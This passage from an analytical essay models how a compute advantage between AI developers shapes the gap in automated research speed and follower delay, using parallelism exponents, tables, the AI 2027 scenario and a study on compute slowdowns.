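In the simplest case, two developers run the same model, and the leader has k times as many chips as the follower. Both split their chips in the same way between running AI researchers and running experiments, so the leader has k times as many AI researchers and k times as much experiment compute. If λ is 1, the leader's research goes k times as fast as the follower's. A lower λ narrows the gap by an amount that depends on which inputs λ applies to.

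### Two formulas for the same race

Forethought applies λ in two ways. When it covers the whole research input, multiplying labour and experiment compute by k multiplies that input by k, so

speedup gap = k^λ

When it covers only parallel labour, the extra copies contribute a factor of k^(λα) and the extra experiments a factor of k^(1−α), so

speedup gap = k^(λα + 1 − α)

If the leader has ten times the follower's compute, λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the leader's research goes 4.0 times as fast as the follower's under the broad formula, which applies λ to all inputs, and 6.3 times as fast under the narrow one. Under the narrow formula, even if extra copies were useless, ten times the experiment compute would still make the leader 3.2 times as fast.

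Adding experiments can bring diminishing returns, much as adding researchers does, because two experiments may test the same idea and a thousand run at once can't build on each other's results. This favours the broad formula. But a developer can also use extra chips to run larger experiments, which duplicate nothing, and this favours the other formula. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a compromise, with an exponent of about 0.5 on coding labour and a separate one of 0.65 on experiment compute. Ten times as much of both must therefore speed up experiments by a factor between 10^0.5 and 10^0.65, or 3.2 to 4.5, which is much closer to the broad formula's answer.

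Automating research widens the gap between unequal developers under either of Forethought's formulas. While humans do the research, extra chips provide more experiments but no more researchers. The gap between two developers with equally good staffs and a tenfold difference in compute would be 2.0 under the broad formula or 3.2 under the narrow one. Both figures double once chips also supply the researchers.

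The k in these formulas should be the ratio of compute used for research, which may differ from the ratio of total compute. Dean expects the leading company to use about 41% of its compute for running AI researchers and their experiments by the end of 2027, and about 20% for serving customers. Suppose a follower with half the leader's total compute served no customers and used that 20% for research instead. The ratio of research compute would fall from 2 to 1.3, and the gap under the broad formula would fall from 1.52 to 1.19.

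A leader could also use its extra chips to run faster copies, but this option doesn't change the formulas. As long as λ is constant, the best speed for each copy doesn't depend on how many chips a developer has, so both developers choose the same speed and the leader runs more copies.

### From a speed gap to a delay

Forecasters usually care less about relative speeds than about how long the follower takes to reach what the leader already has. Under the broad formula, that delay is easy to work out. While compute stays fixed, the two growth rates are

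follower's growth rate = f(S)

leader's growth rate = k^λ × f(S)

S is the developer's level of software, and f is any function of it. It can account for ideas getting harder to find, AI researchers getting better and software approaching a limit. At a given level of software, f(S) is the same for both developers, so the follower needs k^λ times as long for the next doubling. This holds for every doubling, so the follower takes the same path as the leader but needs k^λ times as long to cover it.

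Forethought similarly notes that, in its simulations, doubling the initial speed makes the whole intelligence explosion happen twice as fast and doubles its maximum pace.

The table applies this to a leader with ten times the follower's compute and to a follower with half the leader's. The narrow columns replace k^λ with the narrow formula and set α to 0.5.

| λ | Speedup gap with ten times the compute, broad | Same, narrow | Months a follower with half the compute needs for the leader's 12, broad | Same, narrow |
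|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 19.5 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 24 | 24 |

If the leader has twice the follower's compute and takes a year to finish, the choice of λ changes the follower's arrival time by up to eight months. The choice of formula matters about as much as a moderate change in λ. At a λ of 0.4, switching from the broad formula to the narrow one has the same effect as raising λ to 0.7.

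The follower's delay is proportional to the length of the takeoff, so it is shorter in a fast takeoff. With Forethought's middle values and r held at 1.2, the leader completes ten doublings of software in 3.2 months. A follower with half the compute and a λ of 0.6 needs 4.9 months, so it finishes 1.7 months later. If the initial speedup is 2 instead of 8, the leader needs 13 months and the follower finishes almost seven months later. The leader's software is equally far ahead in both cases when it completes its ten doublings, so a lead of 1.7 months in the fast takeoff can be worth as much as a lead of almost seven months in the slow one.

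### The software gap keeps growing

A penalty that narrows the speed gap does not stop the leader's software from getting further ahead. This is clearest when r is 1, because each developer then improves at a steady exponential rate. With half the compute and a λ of 0.6, the follower completes 6.6 doublings while the leader completes ten. The leader's software is then 3.4 doublings ahead, or about 10.6 times as good as the follower's. By the leader's twentieth doubling, it is 112 times as good.

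A harsher penalty slows this divergence but can't prevent it. After the leader's software has doubled ten times, it is 5.4 times as good as the follower's if λ is 0.4, and 32 times as good if λ is 1.

At a λ of 0.6, the leader ends its ten doublings with 21 times as much AI labour as the follower, because it has 10.6 times the software and twice the chips. Yet its software grows only 1.52 times as fast. The leader has made easier improvements that the follower has yet to find, so its remaining improvements are harder, and when r is 1, this added difficulty exactly cancels the benefit of its better software.

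### What happens to a head start

When r is not 1, the leader's better software changes its speed relative to the follower's. To separate this effect from that of compute, suppose two developers have equal compute but one automates its research a month before the other. The follower then takes the same path a month later, so the leader stays one month ahead. How much better the leader's software is at any given time depends on r. The table uses Forethought's starting pace, at which software first doubles in 11 days, and keeps p at 0.3.

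| r | Leader's software relative to the follower's when the follower starts | Same, when the leader has completed ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.9 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 1.2 | 6.7 times | 11 times |

If r is above 1, the leader's software doubles faster each month, so a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in software. If r is below 1, the follower gradually catches up.

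With r at 1.2, however, the advantage in speed is small. A developer whose software is 11 times as good improves only 13% faster than a rival with the same compute. Doubling its chips would make it 52% faster under the broad formula. To match the speed of a rival with twice its compute, a developer would need software about 4,000 times as good. At Forethought's middle values, therefore, chips matter far more for speed than a head start does. A higher r would make the head start more valuable.

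The limit on software in Forethought's simulations eventually helps the follower. With the paper's middle values, a λ of 0.6 and half the leader's compute, the follower falls further behind for about seven and a half months, until the leader's software is about 56 times as good as its own. The follower then starts to catch up, because the leader's progress slows as it nears the limit. After 20 months, the leader's software is only about nine times as good. If a developer could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one, by winning most customers or gaining a military advantage, the follower would catch up too late for it to matter.

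All these calculations assume that the follower makes every discovery itself. In practice, it can also read papers, hire the leader's staff or steal secrets. Suppose each of the leader's ideas reached the follower within six months. Without these leaks, a follower with half the compute would fall six months behind after 12 months if λ is 1, after 18 months if λ is 0.6, and after 25 months if λ is 0.4. From then on, leaks would keep the delay from growing beyond six months, whatever the value of λ.

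### The leader and follower in AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes a race of this kind. In August 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute. China has 10%, almost all of it used by DeepCent. OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10.

The ratio of the multipliers is 2.5, but the ratio of compute is only 2. For compute alone to explain the difference, the exponent would have to be about 1.32, since 2^1.32 is about 2.5. An exponent below 1 would give a ratio below 2, so OpenBrain must have some other advantage.

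The obvious explanation for DeepCent's lower multiplier is that OpenBrain has a better model. DeepCent is still using Agent-2, which it stole in February and has since trained further, while OpenBrain has moved on to Agent-3. Dean's forecast gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 10 in the second quarter of 2027. DeepCent is two months behind, so it has roughly the multiplier that OpenBrain had two months earlier. The age of DeepCent's models is enough to explain its multiplier without any loss from having fewer chips.

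A multiplier compares a company only with itself, so it also leaves out much of the benefit of extra compute. OpenBrain's larger supply of experiment compute would help its human researchers as well, so that part of its advantage cancels out. Only the additional copies remain, and at a combined exponent of 0.3, twice as many copies raise the multiplier by a factor of 1.23. Better models must then account for the remaining factor of 2.0. The actual gap in research speed includes the benefit of experiment compute, and counting that in full with an α of 0.5 gives 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

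This is hard to reconcile with another statement in the scenario, that DeepCent is going at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". Blaming compute fits a moderate exponent. At a λ of 0.6, half the compute produces a gap of 1.52 under the broad formula or 1.74 under the narrow one, which is most of the way to 2. But a gap of 2 is smaller than the multipliers would give. Counting progress from larger training runs as part of "pace", along with progress from better algorithms, would not fully explain the difference. If the two had contributed equally before AI began to help, and only algorithms sped up, OpenBrain's total progress would be 13 times the old rate and DeepCent's 5.5 times, which is still a ratio of 2.4. More likely, "half" is a loose description, or an average over the preceding months.

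The best test of λ in the scenario is DeepCent's two-month lag behind OpenBrain. When DeepCent stole Agent-2, it had the same model as OpenBrain and about half the compute, which is almost exactly the simple race described above. Six months after the theft, in August, DeepCent had reached the level that OpenBrain reached in June, after four months. DeepCent therefore took 1.5 times as long, which, with a twofold difference in compute, implies a λ of 0.58 under the broad formula.

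Two details in the story complicate this estimate. DeepCent's chips were of mixed types and lower average quality, and it took about a month to get them working nearly as efficiently as OpenBrain's. Its effective disadvantage was therefore more than twofold at first, which would make the true λ lower. But a spy was also passing it OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets until August. Without that help it would have been further behind, which would make λ higher. The delay is a guess in a work of fiction, so the estimate shows that the story is roughly consistent with a moderate exponent but provides no evidence about real AI companies.

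The delay and the multipliers are also compatible. The 1.5 comes from comparing how long the two companies took to make the same progress, while the 2.5 comes from comparing them on the same day. On that day OpenBrain has had two more months of accelerating progress, so its AI systems are better as well as more numerous.

### Pooling compute

In the scenario, the White House also considers taking other American companies' data centres and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The effect on research speed depends on the exponent λ. At 0.6, OpenBrain's research would speed up by a factor of 1.7 under the broad formula and 2.1 under the narrow one. Its compute advantage over DeepCent would rise from twofold to fivefold. If the two companies had equal models, the speedup gap would rise from 1.5 to 2.6 under the broad formula and from 1.7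 to 3.6 under the narrow one.

If λ were 0.4, the same seizure would give OpenBrain two and a half times the compute but make it only 1.4 times as fast under the broad formula. A harsher penalty weakens the case for concentrating chips in one company, at least if the aim is to speed up research. The other companies would also lose research, some of which might have explored directions that OpenBrain neglected.

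Leading American companies are likely to have more similar amounts of compute. Dean expects the largest two or three each to use 15% to 20% of the world's total by the end of 2027. With a λ of 0.6, the broad formula implies that a company with 20% would progress 1.19 times as fast as one with 15%. If they began with the same model and their compute stayed fixed, the smaller company would be 1.9 months behind after a year. It could easily make up that difference by training a slightly better model or making a few better choices about what to study.

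### When extra copies stop helping

If useful research effort has a ceiling, as in Trammell's model, a lead in compute is less valuable. How much less depends on whether the follower has also reached the ceiling.

Suppose the follower's AI workforce is 100 times the size of the original human team and the leader's is 1,000 times. The table shows the leader's speed relative to the follower's, with λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5. The gap follows the narrow formula in the middle column, where the ceiling limits only the number of useful copies, and the broad formula in the last column, where the ceiling limits experiments and copies together.

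| Ceiling, as a multiple of the original team | Ceiling on copies only | Ceiling on all research inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 300 (binds the leader only) | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 or lower (binds both) | 3.2 | 1.0 |

When the ceiling of 300 limits only the leader, 700 of every 1,000 copies add nothing, and the follower can close part of the gap by expanding its own workforce towards 300. When the ceiling limits both developers and covers all research inputs, the leader's extra chips don't increase its speed. The last column is closer to Trammell's argument, because sequential steps within experiments limit how much experiment compute is useful as well as how many researchers are.

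A leader that has reached a ceiling on copies would put the surplus chips to other uses. Moving them to experiments would not help much. In Dean's forecast for 2027, copies take up only 6% of the company's compute and experiments up to 35%, so the chips from 70% of the copies would increase experiment compute by 12% and research speed by about 6%. Running the remaining copies faster would help more. At the prices OpenAI charges for its Fast service, the same chips could roughly double their speed, and the gap would return to about 6, unless the ceiling comes from long training runs.

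The table also assumes that both developers face the same ceiling, but a leader with better software may be able to coordinate more researchers than its rival. If both have more copies than they can use, the one with better methods for dividing and combining work will be faster. A follower that developed such methods first could overtake a leader with ten times its compute.

### What if compute keeps growing?

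So far, each developer's compute has been held fixed, but AI companies have been adding chips very quickly, and some forecasters treat this growth as the main cause of software progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examined what would happen to progress if compute growth slowed. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

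Their model uses the Jones equation with experiment compute as the only research input, so λ describes the diminishing returns to experiment compute. A λ from this model would therefore not be comparable to one that describes parallel labour, even though the symbol and the equation are the same.

If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times that rate. The time horizon depends on the product of algorithm quality and training compute. Because the time horizon and compute have both grown exponentially, Whitfill and colleagues infer that the horizon is a power of that product. If all research and training compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. When they added human researchers to the model and kept their numbers rising at the old rate, halving the growth of compute slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

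One test of the power law compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms. The results were close to a power law in which ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, though less so after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The test supports the power law only modestly because it covered just two families.

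They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

Suppose, in the same model, that the follower always has half the leader's compute. The follower's compute today then equals the leader's one doubling time ago. Once the effects of their starting points have faded, which the model implies takes only months, the follower's algorithms are also where the leader's were at that time. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute had grown about as fast as the time horizon, so a follower with half of it would be about seven months behind. The value of λ does not affect this delay; it affects only how much better the leader's algorithms are at any given moment, and only through the ratio λ/β.

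Whitfill and colleagues assume that labour doesn't limit progress, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by AI researchers. That assumption looked weaker by November 2026, when METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. The limit on the follower's delay doesn't depend on that assumption, however. Suppose two developers start with the same software, AI does all their research, and the leader has twice the follower's compute. If the follower's compute doubles every seven months, then after seven months it has as much compute as the leader had at the start, and software at least as good. It can then repeat the leader's path, so it never falls more than seven months behind. If compute grew half as fast, the limit would be 14 months.

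The follower's growing stock of chips helps it more in a longer takeoff. If the leader's takeoff lasts several years, this growth keeps the follower's delay from becoming much longer than half a year, and λ has little influence on the delay. If the leader's takeoff lasts only three months, the follower's compute grows by about a third in that time, so the follower goes through most of its own takeoff with far less compute than the leader had. The delay then depends mainly on the speedup gap, and therefore on λ.
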